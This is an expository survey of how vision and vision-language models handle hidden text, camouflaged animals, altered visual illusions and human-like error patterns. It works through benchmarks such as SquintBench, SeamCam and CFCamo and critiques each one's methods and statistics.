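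MarrBench is more useful for showing how models inspect a picture when they choose their own views. Tang and colleagues gave each model a tool that could crop, resize or adjust the picture. Crops made up 68 to 88 per cent of the views among the four best models. Zooming in suits most of these tasks, but it would make a large hidden figure harder to find. A model could use the same tool to shrink the picture instead, if it had reason to suspect a hidden figure.

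### Text that people read by squinting

Peng and colleagues' main test, SquintBench, uses 1,076 real images from an online moderation system. Most are profile photos in which someone has hidden a web address or a slogan to get it past automated review. The researchers call this hidden text "squint text". Nearly all the images contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters.

For each piece of text, the score depends on how many characters a model gets wrong:

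score = 1 − (edits / length of the longer string)

An edit adds, removes or changes one character, and any score below 0.5 counts as zero. If the hidden word is LAKESIDE, a model that answers LAKSIDE is one edit off and scores 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 out of 100. Six people averaged 98.6 on SquintBench.

| Model | Original picture | Shrunk to an eighth | Shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
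| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

People did far better than the models, although the researchers collected these images as examples of what automated review misses, which makes low model scores more likely. The ranking of the models is less informative. In 561 of its 947 failures on the original pictures, GPT-6 Astra replied that it could not read the text or view the image, so its score may understate what it can make out. The ranking also depends on the script. Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 5 did equally well on the Latin letters, and Qwen's lead came from the Chinese characters.

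Shrinking the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels greatly improved the scores of Gemini and the two Qwen models but made Claude's worse. Claude's empty answers fell from 437 to 162, while its completely wrong transcriptions rose from 307 to 607. This suggests that Claude detected text more often in the smaller pictures but still could not read it.

### How much of the text gets through

Detecting text and reading it are also separate inside a model. Peng and colleagues generated pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they contained hidden text, and recorded the activity of Qwen3.5-9B's image network. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity which pictures had text. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random picture with text above a random picture without it. The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98, depending on the layer,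 compared with 0.5 for chance.

Identifying the characters was much harder. With ten possible Chinese characters, the best AUC was 0.72, and with ten Latin letters it was 0.61. The image network therefore does pick up information about the hidden figure, but mostly just that one is present.

Part of the difficulty is that the evidence covers a small area of the picture. A probe that used only the patches covered by the characters reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the same number of random patches from the area around the text. Choosing those patches could reveal the character's shape, so the researchers also moved the selection while keeping its shape. The AUC dropped to 0.65, which suggests that the location matters and not only the shape of the selection.

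The improvement from shrinking could come from removing fine detail or, in some cases, from giving the model fewer patches to process. In another set of tests, blurring the SquintBench pictures without changing the number of patches raised Qwen's score from 26 to 39. With only 64 patches, a stronger blur raised it from 29 to 67. Fine detail is therefore a major cause of the failure, but the effect of the number of patches is still unclear.

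Increasing local contrast without removing any detail had almost no effect. When the researchers removed only the middle frequencies, the score fell to 11. The lowest frequencies are evidently not enough for reading, probably because they show where a word is but blur its letters together.

### Training a model to read the original picture

Shrinking every picture is an awkward remedy because it destroys small print and other details that a model also needs. Peng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-9B to read hidden text in the original picture, using two copies of the model. The student copy receives only the original, while the teacher copy, whose weights stay fixed, also receives a version shrunk to an eighth and the correct transcription.

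The student writes an answer, and at each step the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the next piece of text. Training adjusts the student to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(T, S) = ½ KL(T ‖ M) + ½ KL(S ‖ M), where M = ½ (T + S)

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P / Q) measures how far P is from Q. The divergence is zero when the two copies give the same probabilities. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone because they also show which other characters look plausible.

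The trained model scored 88.6 on the original SquintBench pictures, compared with 26.5 before training. With ordinary training on the correct answers, the model scored 72.5. The training pictures came from different sources and contained none of the complete strings in the test. On the hidden words in HC-Bench, the score rose from 1.8 to 44.6 per cent without shrinking the pictures. The model became slightly worse at some other tasks, dropping from 95.9 to 93.0 on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents.

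Most of the improvement depended on changing the image network. Training only the language model brought the score to 29.3, while training only the image network brought it to 71.1. Full training raised the probe's AUC for Chinese characters from 0.72 to 0.98. When the researchers replaced the numbers for the patches around the hidden text with an average of the other patches, accuracy on a set of generated pictures fell from 90.5 to 71.5 per cent. Replacing the same number of background patches had no such effect. The trained model was therefore using the hidden text and not just guessing likely words.

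Some of the gain may have come from making the model more likely to report text. A teacher given the correct transcription but no shrunken picture produced a student that scored 41.8. When the teacher was also given a shrunken copy of a different picture, the student scored 78.6, compared with 88.6 for a shrunken copy of the correct picture. The unrelated picture could not have helped the teacher read the letters, so it must have helped in some other way.

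One clue comes from 123 pictures that contained text but for which the untrained student was about to answer that there was none. The teacher with only the transcription gave this empty answer the highest probability for 106 of them. The teacher with both the transcription and the matching shrunken picture did so for only 5. Any second picture, even a mismatched one, may make the teacher less likely to favor the empty answer. The same count for mismatched pictures would test this directly, but Peng and colleagues did not report it.

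The method made no clear difference when the hidden characters were so faint that most of their strokes had disappeared. With a smaller model, Ministral 3-3B, it reached only 12.5, compared with 48.1 for ordinary training. That model often did not use the correct transcription even when it was the teacher.

### Silhouettes and the case for a missing concept

Qwen3.5-9B is unlikely to have missed the hidden words because it lacked the concept of letters. It did very well on documents before the extra training, and it read many more of the hidden words when the researchers blurred or shrank the pictures. Some information about the text did reach the language model, but it was too weak for the model to read the words, and often the model didn't even report that text was there.

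Animals and objects are different, because a model could learn to recognise them without relying on their overall shape. There is old evidence that networks do this. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested a classifier called VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The classifier's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of them, and the correct label for the shape ranked 209th on average. Shape influenced its answers more than texture did for artefacts, but less for animals. A classifier like this would have trouble recognising a cat formed from awnings, whatever the scale of the image.

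In a much larger study, published in iScience on 17 September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's inner details but destroyed its overall outline. None of the networks fully matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

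This result is harder to explain by interference from fine detail, because a black silhouette has no misleading detail. Its outline is clear, yet the networks use it less than people do. If part of having the concept "cat" is recognising a cat from its shape alone, these networks have that part less fully than people do.

Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the researchers see the difference as structural, not a matter of too little data. Comparing trained networks cannot establish this, because the networks may share training methods as well as design. Peng and colleagues greatly improved their model's reading of coarse letters with about 6,000 training examples, without changing its design. Wolff and colleagues' result with CLIP also suggests some flexibility, since blurring alone made it choose by shape about as often as people do. But shape competed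 with texture in their pictures, so the increase could come from weaker texture cues as well as from better recognition of shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a way around this problem. It tests models on pairs of pictures made from the same local pieces, arranged differently so that each picture shows a different object. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. A model that relied on the pieces alone could not tell the two pictures apart.

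Researchers could help separate the two explanations for hidden animals by showing a model only the black-and-white guide used to generate each picture. If the model names the cat in the guide but misses it in the scene, it can recognise the shape but has trouble picking it out from the detail. If it can't name the cat in the guide either, removing detail from the scene is unlikely to help.

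## Camouflaged animals and what makes them hard to find

Shrinking a picture can reveal a cat made of awnings because the cat is lighter on average than its surroundings. Shrinking the picture may not reveal a moth that matches the bark in both average brightness and fine detail. Natural camouflage therefore tests something different from artificially embedded figures, and what it tests depends on how the animal hides and on the viewer's task.

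### Types of camouflage

In background matching, an animal's colour, lightness and pattern resemble those of one or more backgrounds. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* takes this definition from the biologists Stevens and Merilaita. Matching rarely hides an animal completely. *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity* explains that small breaks in the pattern can reveal the animal's outline even when the texture matches well, and that many animals live against several different backgrounds.

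Disruptive markings create false edges that make an animal's true outline hard to find. The copperhead snake has such markings and also matches its background. According to *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping*, a predator may see parts of a disruptively marked animal without recognising that they belong to one prey, which in Gestalt terms is a grouping error.

Disruptive markings also hide targets well from people. In *Defeating Crypsis* (Troscianko, Lown and colleagues, 2013), people searched for hidden targets on a touch screen, and disruptive patterns concealed the targets best. *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* found that the time people took to find a crab depended on disruptive markings as well as on how closely its colour, lightness and pattern matched the background. People also formed "search images", which made them better at finding the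 kind of crab they had just been looking for. The same photograph can therefore be easier or harder for the same person, depending on what they searched for before it.

Masquerade is different because the viewer detects the animal but takes it for something unimportant. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* gives twig-like caterpillars as an example. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes an experiment in which researchers showed such caterpillars to chicks on a blank background, where there was nothing to blend into. Chicks that had met twigs before approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not, so the disguise depended on what the chicks had learned about twigs.

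*Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components* applied similar reasoning to wild birds. The researchers pinned artificial insect wings to brown bark and coloured some of them leaf green. Because green wings do not match bark, any protection had to come from their resemblance to leaves.

### Noticing, outlining and naming

A viewer can notice that an animal is present, outline it, or name it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* that most computer vision research starts with outlining and assumes an animal is present. To test noticing separately, they generated a matching background picture for each of 1,250 pictures of camouflaged animals.

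Naming a camouflaged animal is the most direct test of a concept, because the viewer has to say what kind of animal it is. Noticing it requires only some sign that part of the scene is out of place, such as a patch of bark whose grain runs the wrong way. Outlining it is in between, because knowing what a frog's body looks like helps a viewer decide which patches belong to it, but a network can also outline many animals by following differences in texture. Masquerade, in which an animal resembles an object, separates the tasks most clearly, since someone could outline a caterpillar perfectly and call it a twig.

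Even a correct name can come from the surroundings, as with ducks photographed at a pond.

Recent outlining networks still make mistakes that suggest they depend on local contrast. In one picture from *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026), the network's outline of a ghost pipefish also includes the rock beside it, which has the same texture. In another, the network outlines a striped distractor and misses the animal. *SPEGNet* (2025) describes animals that people can barely see and that all the networks of the time missed at standard resolutions.

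The labels are another problem. *SPEGNet* notes that annotators marked the same kind of animal as camouflaged in one scene and as background in another. Networks tend to outline the animal in both scenes, so they can lose points for finding one that the annotators marked as background.

### Ranking animals by detection delay

An outline shows where an animal is but not how hard it is to find. *Simultaneously Localize, Segment and Rank the Camouflaged Objects* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured this difficulty by having six people look for camouflaged animals while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second. The paper ranked the animals by "detection delay", assuming that better-hidden animals take longer to notice.

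Each person's value was the median time of all their fixations on the animal, and the animal's delay was the median of the six people's values. This delay can differ from the time it takes to notice the animal. If someone's gaze lands on a moth after 1, 2.5 and 4 seconds, their median is 2.5 seconds, although they may have noticed it after one. A person who finds an animal quickly and keeps studying it can therefore make it seem harder to find.

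The researchers also treated misses unevenly in the ranking. They gave an animal the maximum delay if more than half of the people never looked at it, but if only a minority missed it, they left those people out of the calculation. An animal that two of the six people missed could therefore get the same delay as one that everybody found.

The first version of the collection had 2,280 images and three ranks. In *Towards Deeper Understanding of Camouflaged Object Detection* (2022), Lv, Zhang and colleagues extended the rankings to 6,066 images, sorted the animals by delay and divided them into five equal groups, so "hard" means the fifth of this collection with the longest delays rather than a fixed level of difficulty.

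They also trained a network to predict the ranks. Its predictions correlated with the human ranks at only 0.465, barely better than the 0.448 of a standard outlining network trained for the same task. Their network was better at predicting where people would look, with a correlation of 0.767 between the predicted and recorded gaze maps. The two correlations measure different things, but they suggest that a network can learn which parts of an animal attract attention without learning much about how well the animal is hidden.

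### How SeamCam scores camouflage

*SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty without an eye tracker. It treats an animal as well camouflaged if a detection program has trouble locating it even when told what to look for.

The program, Grounding DINO, receives the picture and the animal's name and proposes boxes where the animal might be. SeamCam keeps up to seven boxes that match the name well enough, including some in which the program has little confidence. A second program, SAM-2, turns each box into an outlined region. SeamCam then tries every combination of these regions, up to 127 in all, and compares each with the animal's true outline using intersection over union (IoU):

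IoU = area in both the proposed region and the animal / area in either

camouflage score = 1 − the highest IoU of any combination

Suppose a frog covers 1,000 pixels. One region contains 600 of them and 100 background pixels, so its IoU is 600 / 1,100, or 0.55. Adding a second region with 300 more frog pixels and 50 background pixels raises the IoU to 900 / 1,150, or 0.78. A third region covers only a rock, and including it would lower the IoU, so SeamCam leaves it out. The camouflage score is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

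SeamCam can exclude the rock only by using the true outline. A detection program could propose every rock in the scene without lowering its score, as long as it also proposed the frog. The score therefore measures how well the best available guesses cover the animal, but not whether the program can separate right guesses from wrong ones.

To compare the scores with human judgments, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues showed 94 people pairs of pictures and asked which was "more camouflaged". After exclusions, 2,290 pairs remained. SeamCam matched the majority choice on 78.8 per cent of them, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was about 54 per cent for CamOT, an earlier score based on how closely the animal's visual features match the background's.

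The researchers chose SeamCam's settings using 100 of the same comparisons, but this can't explain the result. Even if SeamCam got all 100 right, its agreement on the rest would still be about 78 per cent. When the researchers replaced the detection and outlining programs, agreement stayed between 77.5 and 79.7 per cent.

SeamCam handles disruptive markings better than CamOT does. CamOT can rate an animal as unlike its background because of strong contrasts within its body, even if those contrasts hide it well. SeamCam gives a high score whenever the markings prevent the programs from recovering the animal's outline. It is less suited to masquerade, because naming the stick insect in advance removes much of its protection.

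The human judgments also differ from detection delay, because people had no time limit and compared the look of two pictures. They could find both animals immediately and still judge one better camouflaged. Larger differences between SeamCam scores did not correspond to larger majorities in these judgments (a rank correlation of 0.011). A good scale of difficulty should separate two pictures more widely when people agree more strongly about them, though Karimi Monsefi and colleagues treat the lack of correlation as a sign of stability. SeamCam is better supported as a way to choose the harder of two pictures than as a measure of how much harder it is.

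### A network compared with Shepard's law

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that people and animals generalise from one thing to another according to a universal law. If a pigeon learns to peck at one colour, it will also peck at similar colours, but less often as they become less similar. Shepard measured generalisation between items i and j as

g = √(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj))

Here p_ij is the probability of giving j the response learned for i. If each item gets its own response 90 per cent of the time and the other's 30 per cent of the time, g is 0.33.

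The law states that g falls with the distance d between the items in "psychological space", usually exponentially:

g = exp(−kd), where k sets how fast it falls.

Psychological space is a map that places items closer together the more similar they seem to the viewer. If g falls from 1 to 0.5 over one unit of distance, it halves again to 0.25 over the next. If it fell in a straight line, it would reach zero after two units.

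Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. In one task, people judged how likely an animal was to have a made-up enzyme if another animal had it. In another, they rated how similar two pictures were. An exponential curve fitted the similarity ratings better than a straight line for all three kinds of picture.

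In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) looked for the same law in AlexNet. They trained it to sort 3,019 pictures, 1,825 of them showing camouflaged animals, into 15 kinds of animal. Camouflage made this naming task much harder. A network trained only on clear pictures correctly named 83 per cent of new clear pictures but only 52 per cent of camouflaged ones. Accuracy on camouflaged pictures was 59 per cent after training on camouflaged pictures alone and 65 per cent after training on clear pictures and then camouflaged ones.

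The researchers then used the activity of the network's last 15 units, one per kind of animal, to place each picture on a three-dimensional map. For example, they plotted the "frog" unit's activity for each frog picture against the picture's distance from the centre of the frog group. The points split into two branches, one rising and one falling, rather than forming the single falling curve that the law predicts.

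They next searched the map for a different centre from which activity would fall steadily with distance. They found such "true centers", but activity fell almost linearly rather than exponentially. Clear and camouflaged pictures of the same animal lay along the same line, with the camouflaged ones mostly near the bottom.

This is weak evidence that the network follows Shepard's law, because the search was designed to find a decline. The map's geometry may also explain the result. The map is built from the same activity that the curve plots, so "frog" activity may increase from one side of the map to the other. Activity would then rise in one direction from the middle of the group and fall in the other, but from a point far enough towards the high side, it would fall towards almost every frog picture. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how easily it finds such a centre.

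The straight line is not strong evidence against the law either, because Rustom and colleagues plotted the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a score that falls in a straight line can produce a probability that falls almost exponentially. Their conclusion that the environment shapes object recognition, independently of the organism or machine, goes well beyond what this comparison shows.

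### Training a model to refocus

Vision-language models can attempt to detect whether a picture contains a camouflaged animal, identify its category and draw a box around it, all in one answer. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this in *Align and Surpass Human Camouflaged Perception*. The prompts included example searches that zoomed in on a suspicious area, adjusted the box or zoomed out again.

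The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The rewards came in stages, first for the right format and a correct yes-or-no answer, then also for the category, and finally for the box's overlap with the animal. Giving all the rewards from the start worked much worse.

Shen and colleagues claim that the trained model does better than people. They compared the two on a hand-picked set of very hard pictures, giving people ten seconds to find each animal.

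| Viewer | Presence correct | Category correct | Box with IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 46% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 42% | 28% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 92% | 80% | 55% |

The presence scores are the least convincing. The box percentages are consistent with a total of 104 pictures, each containing an animal, and so are nearly all the presence scores. The presence test may therefore have used only pictures with animals, in which case a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. Training may have made the model more likely to answer "yes", and people may have answered "no" when they were unsure.

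Viewers chose each animal's category from five options (aquatic, terrestrial, flying, amphibian and other) and did not have to name the species. A model can often choose "aquatic" from the water alone. GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 78 per cent of the pictures but located the animal well in only 14 per cent. For people, the two figures were nearly the same.

The box scores are the best evidence for the claim, since drawing an accurate box is hard without some information about where the animal is. The trained model succeeded on 57 pictures and people on 44. But the study doesn't give the number of participants, and the model had trained on about 14,000 pictures from the same collections. The result supports the claim that the model did better on these pictures with a ten-second limit, but not that it perceives camouflage better in general.

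It is also unclear whether the model refocuses. Adding the example searches raised its success with boxes from 42 to 55 per cent. However, the prompt asks the model to "simulate" a focusing process, and the intermediate boxes are part of its written answer, so they may not show which parts of the picture it used.

### Removing the animal

*CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026) tested whether a model's "yes" depends on the animal by removing the animals from 2,352 test pictures. An image-editing model filled each animal's outline with plausible background and left the rest of the scene in place. The model under test could draw a box or answer that there was no camouflaged object. Under a measure called pair accuracy, it got credit for a pair only if it drew a box on the original and answered that there was none in the edited copy.

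Ordinary camouflage tests contain only pictures with animals, so they cannot distinguish a model that detects the animal from one that always draws a box. Seg-R1-7B, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, drew boxes on 81 per cent of the originals in COD10K, the largest of the three test sets, and on 38 per cent of the copies with no animal. The animal's presence evidently affected the model's answers, but a box alone was poor evidence that it had detected an animal.

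Li and colleagues trained their own model, CFCamo, on pairs of pictures. Apart from smaller rewards for a valid format and an accurate outline, the reward for each pair was

R = (D_o − D_c) + 2(A_c − A_o) + D_o A_c

D is 1 if the model draws a box, and A is 1 if it abstains. The subscripts o and c refer to the original and the edited copy. A model that always draws a box scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always abstains also scores 0. A model that draws a box only on the original scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

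| Model, tested on COD10K | Box on original | Abstains on edited copy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 73.9% | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| Seg-R1-7B | 81.2% | 62.1% | 48.5% |
| CFCamo | 94.0% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| CFCamo without paired training | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The last two rows show two versions of the same model, trained the same way except that the reinforcement learning for one version used only the original pictures. On a standard outlining test, their scores for structural similarity were almost identical, 0.875 with paired training and 0.879 without it, even though the version without it drew a box on nearly every empty scene. The test could not reveal this problem because the model is told in the prompt that an animal is present.

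Changing the balance of examples in an earlier stage of training could also shift the model's answers. With three "draw a box" examples for every "abstain" example, the model drew boxes on 90 per cent of the original images in another test set, CAMO. With the ratio reversed, it drew them on 16 per cent. If a test has no empty scenes, its presence score can therefore reflect a model's tendency to say "yes" as much as its ability to see the animal. Shen and colleagues' comparison with people has the same problem.

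Pair accuracy also has limitations. It counts any valid box on the original as correct, even one around a rock. And because the same editing model made the training and test copies, CFCamo could have learned to abstain when it detected traces of editing. That can't fully explain the abstentions, because Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on most edited copies before any such training. A useful control would edit a patch of background of the same size and leave the animal in place. A model that responds to the animal should still draw a box around it.

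CFCamo also tests only whether a model detects an animal, so a model could pass without distinguishing a frog from a lizard. Researchers could test for the concept of a frog by replacing the frog with an equally well-hidden lizard and checking whether the model's answer changes from "frog" to "lizard".

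## When the same answer does not show the same concept

Removing the animal from a camouflage picture can catch a model that always answers "yes". Similarly, altering a famous illusion so that the expected answer is wrong can catch a model that gives that answer because it recognises the figure, since it will probably give the same answer again.

### An ordinary duck

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known figures so that they still resembled the originals but contained no trick. The duck-rabbit became an ordinary duck. The Müller-Lyer arrows, whose equal shafts look unequal because of the fins at their ends, became a pair with shafts of very different lengths. Nearly every figure also had a control, a simpler picture for the same question.

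Eight models answered questions such as "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" Ullman scored each answer 1 if it was what a person might say and 0 if not. To score 1 on an original illusion, a model could either report the false appearance or point out the illusion. On the other pictures, it had to report what was there.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro did best on the original illusions, but they also reported a majority of the altered versions as illusions. When Ullman began each question with "In the following visual illusion", these three models said this about all or nearly all of the altered versions. The other five models did poorly overall.

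The added phrase is false for the altered pictures, so a model might accept it because the user said it. The results without the phrase are better evidence of memory, but they come from one altered picture per illusion, scored by one person, with no human participants. The three leading models also described some of the controls as illusions. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, since people mostly ask "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" about a famous illusion.

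If a model calls a picture of an ordinary duck a duck-rabbit, then its answer of "both" for Jastrow's drawing is poor evidence that it has detected a rabbit in it.

### What is there and what it looks like

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models two separate multiple-choice questions about each picture. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two red circles are the same size, but one looks bigger because smaller circles surround it. The models had to say which red circle is bigger and which appears bigger. In the fake version, the red circle that looks bigger really is bigger. The controls leave out the surrounding circles.

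The researchers tested a sample of the pictures on 52 people and dropped the Ponzo illusion because their version fooled only 28.9 per cent of them. This left 112 pictures of 14 illusions. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which both answers were correct. For people, this is based on their most common answers.

| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 75.0 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
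| Fake illusion | 14.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Control for the fake illusion | 52.4 | 11.8 | 100.0 |

For the models, the last two rows cover only pictures where the model got the genuine version fully correct (21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude). On most of the fake illusions, both models correctly said which circle appeared bigger but then said that the circles were really the same size, which is the textbook answer to the genuine illusion.

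The controls support the memory explanation for GPT-4o, which got 3 of the 21 fake illusions right but 11 of the controls. They support it much less for Claude, which got only 2 of 17 controls right and so usually failed to report real differences even when the parts that create the illusion were missing. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to answer "the same", which would also raise their scores on the genuine illusions. The instruction to answer "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" may add to this tendency by hinting that appearances are misleading.

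### Retests of newer models

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families on 27 classic illusions. They asked each model whether two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the original illusions and 4.5 per cent on versions where the two things really did differ. A model that always judged them to be the same would score 100 per cent on the originals and 0 per cent on the other versions.

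On controls without the parts that cause the illusion, GPT-5's score fell from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent when the difference was real. It therefore missed many differences even with no famous figure to recall, but far more when there was one. Sun and colleagues divide the drop on the illusion images by the drop on the controls and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of memory. The ratio was 1.97 for GPT-5, 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and below 1 for every Qwen model. Memory is therefore probably not the only cause of these failures.

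Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But a model that compared the sizes accurately would get both kinds of picture right, so the instruction may just have changed GPT-5's usual answer from "same" to "different".

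In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the parts that cause the illusion, for instance by swapping the fins so that the other line looks longer. A model that simply prefers to answer "top" would then choose the illusory side half the time.

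When allowed to reason before answering, Sonnet chose the illusory side in 81 per cent of the answers that named a side. After being told that the two things were equal, it still did so in 85 per cent. But when asked which line was actually longer, or which disc was actually larger, it gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It also detected real differences of 10 per cent in the controls. Sonnet separated fact from appearance much better than GPT-4o did in the earlier study.

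Some answers seem to come from recognising the figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, notches in three discs suggest the corners of a triangle. When the notches faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one 90 to 100 per cent of the time. They made similar mistakes with control images for the Fraser spiral and for two figures that seem to move.

Reversing the fins rules out a fixed answer, but a model could still detect which way the fins point and recall how people say such lines look. Watanabe accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish this from a human-like illusion.

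Neither retest included the duck-rabbit, so neither shows whether newer models would still mistake Ullman's ordinary duck for an illusion. Sun and colleagues used illusions of size, brightness and orientation, and Watanabe left out figures with no single correct answer.

Researchers can also reduce the influence of memory by avoiding famous figures. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs of real scenes that people misread and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2. But the photographs came from web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the study included no altered versions to test for this.

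### Error consistency

Even when nobody is reciting an answer, two observers can be equally accurate and find different pictures hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether they succeed and fail on the same pictures. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

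Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 per cent of the pictures. By chance, both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. If they agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures.

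In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, that share is half.

The measure can detect differences that accuracy does not. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.33, but it was only 0.07 between people and either the brain-inspired CORnet-S or ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier. The two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so CORnet-S's brain-like design had not made its errors noticeably more humanlike.

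A high κ does not prove that two observers share a concept. If one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a chair, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, different sorting algorithms always produce the same sorted list, so matching output doesn't show that the method is the same.

### More accurate than people, less like them

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) applied error consistency to 45 models: 15 image networks, including CLIP; 7 open vision-language models; and 23 commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. The researchers collected no new human data, but reused pictures and answers from earlier experiments on grouping.

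Their most informative task was naming 80 solid black silhouettes, with 16 categories to choose from. It is the only one of their four tasks that measures both accuracy and error consistency. Ten people did the task, with a mean accuracy of 0.719 and an average error consistency (κ) of 0.489 between pairs of people.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but 30 of those had a κ below 0.489. Some newer versions of Claude were more accurate than their predecessors but made errors in patterns less like people's.

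| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Gives the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.471 | 0.713 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5 | 0.785 | 0.470 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 | 0.865 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.700 | 0.452 | 0.662 |

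Accuracy is the share of silhouettes that the observer named correctly. The third column shows whether the observer made errors on the same silhouettes as people did. In the last column, an answer earns credit if it matches the most common human answer, even if that answer was wrong, so a model loses credit for a correct answer where most people were wrong.

Opus 4.7 named three more silhouettes correctly than Opus 4.6 did, but it gave the most common human answer on ten fewer. Both measures suggest that it became less like people. The evidence that Sonnet 5 also did is weaker, because its κ was lower than Sonnet 4.6's but it gave the most common human answer just as often.

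The study's title fits some of the models better than the whole group. GPT-5.4 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 and slightly more consistent with people. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, so the more accurate models tended to have somewhat more human-like error patterns.

Part of the drop in κ for the newer Claude models could be a side effect of their accuracy. A person who is right 71.9 per cent of the time could have a κ of at most 0.85 with Opus 4.6, given that model's accuracy. With Opus 4.7 the maximum is 0.74, because a more accurate model has to get some pictures right that the person gets wrong. The actual κ fell by 0.26, which is more than the maximum fell, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the whole drop unavoidable.

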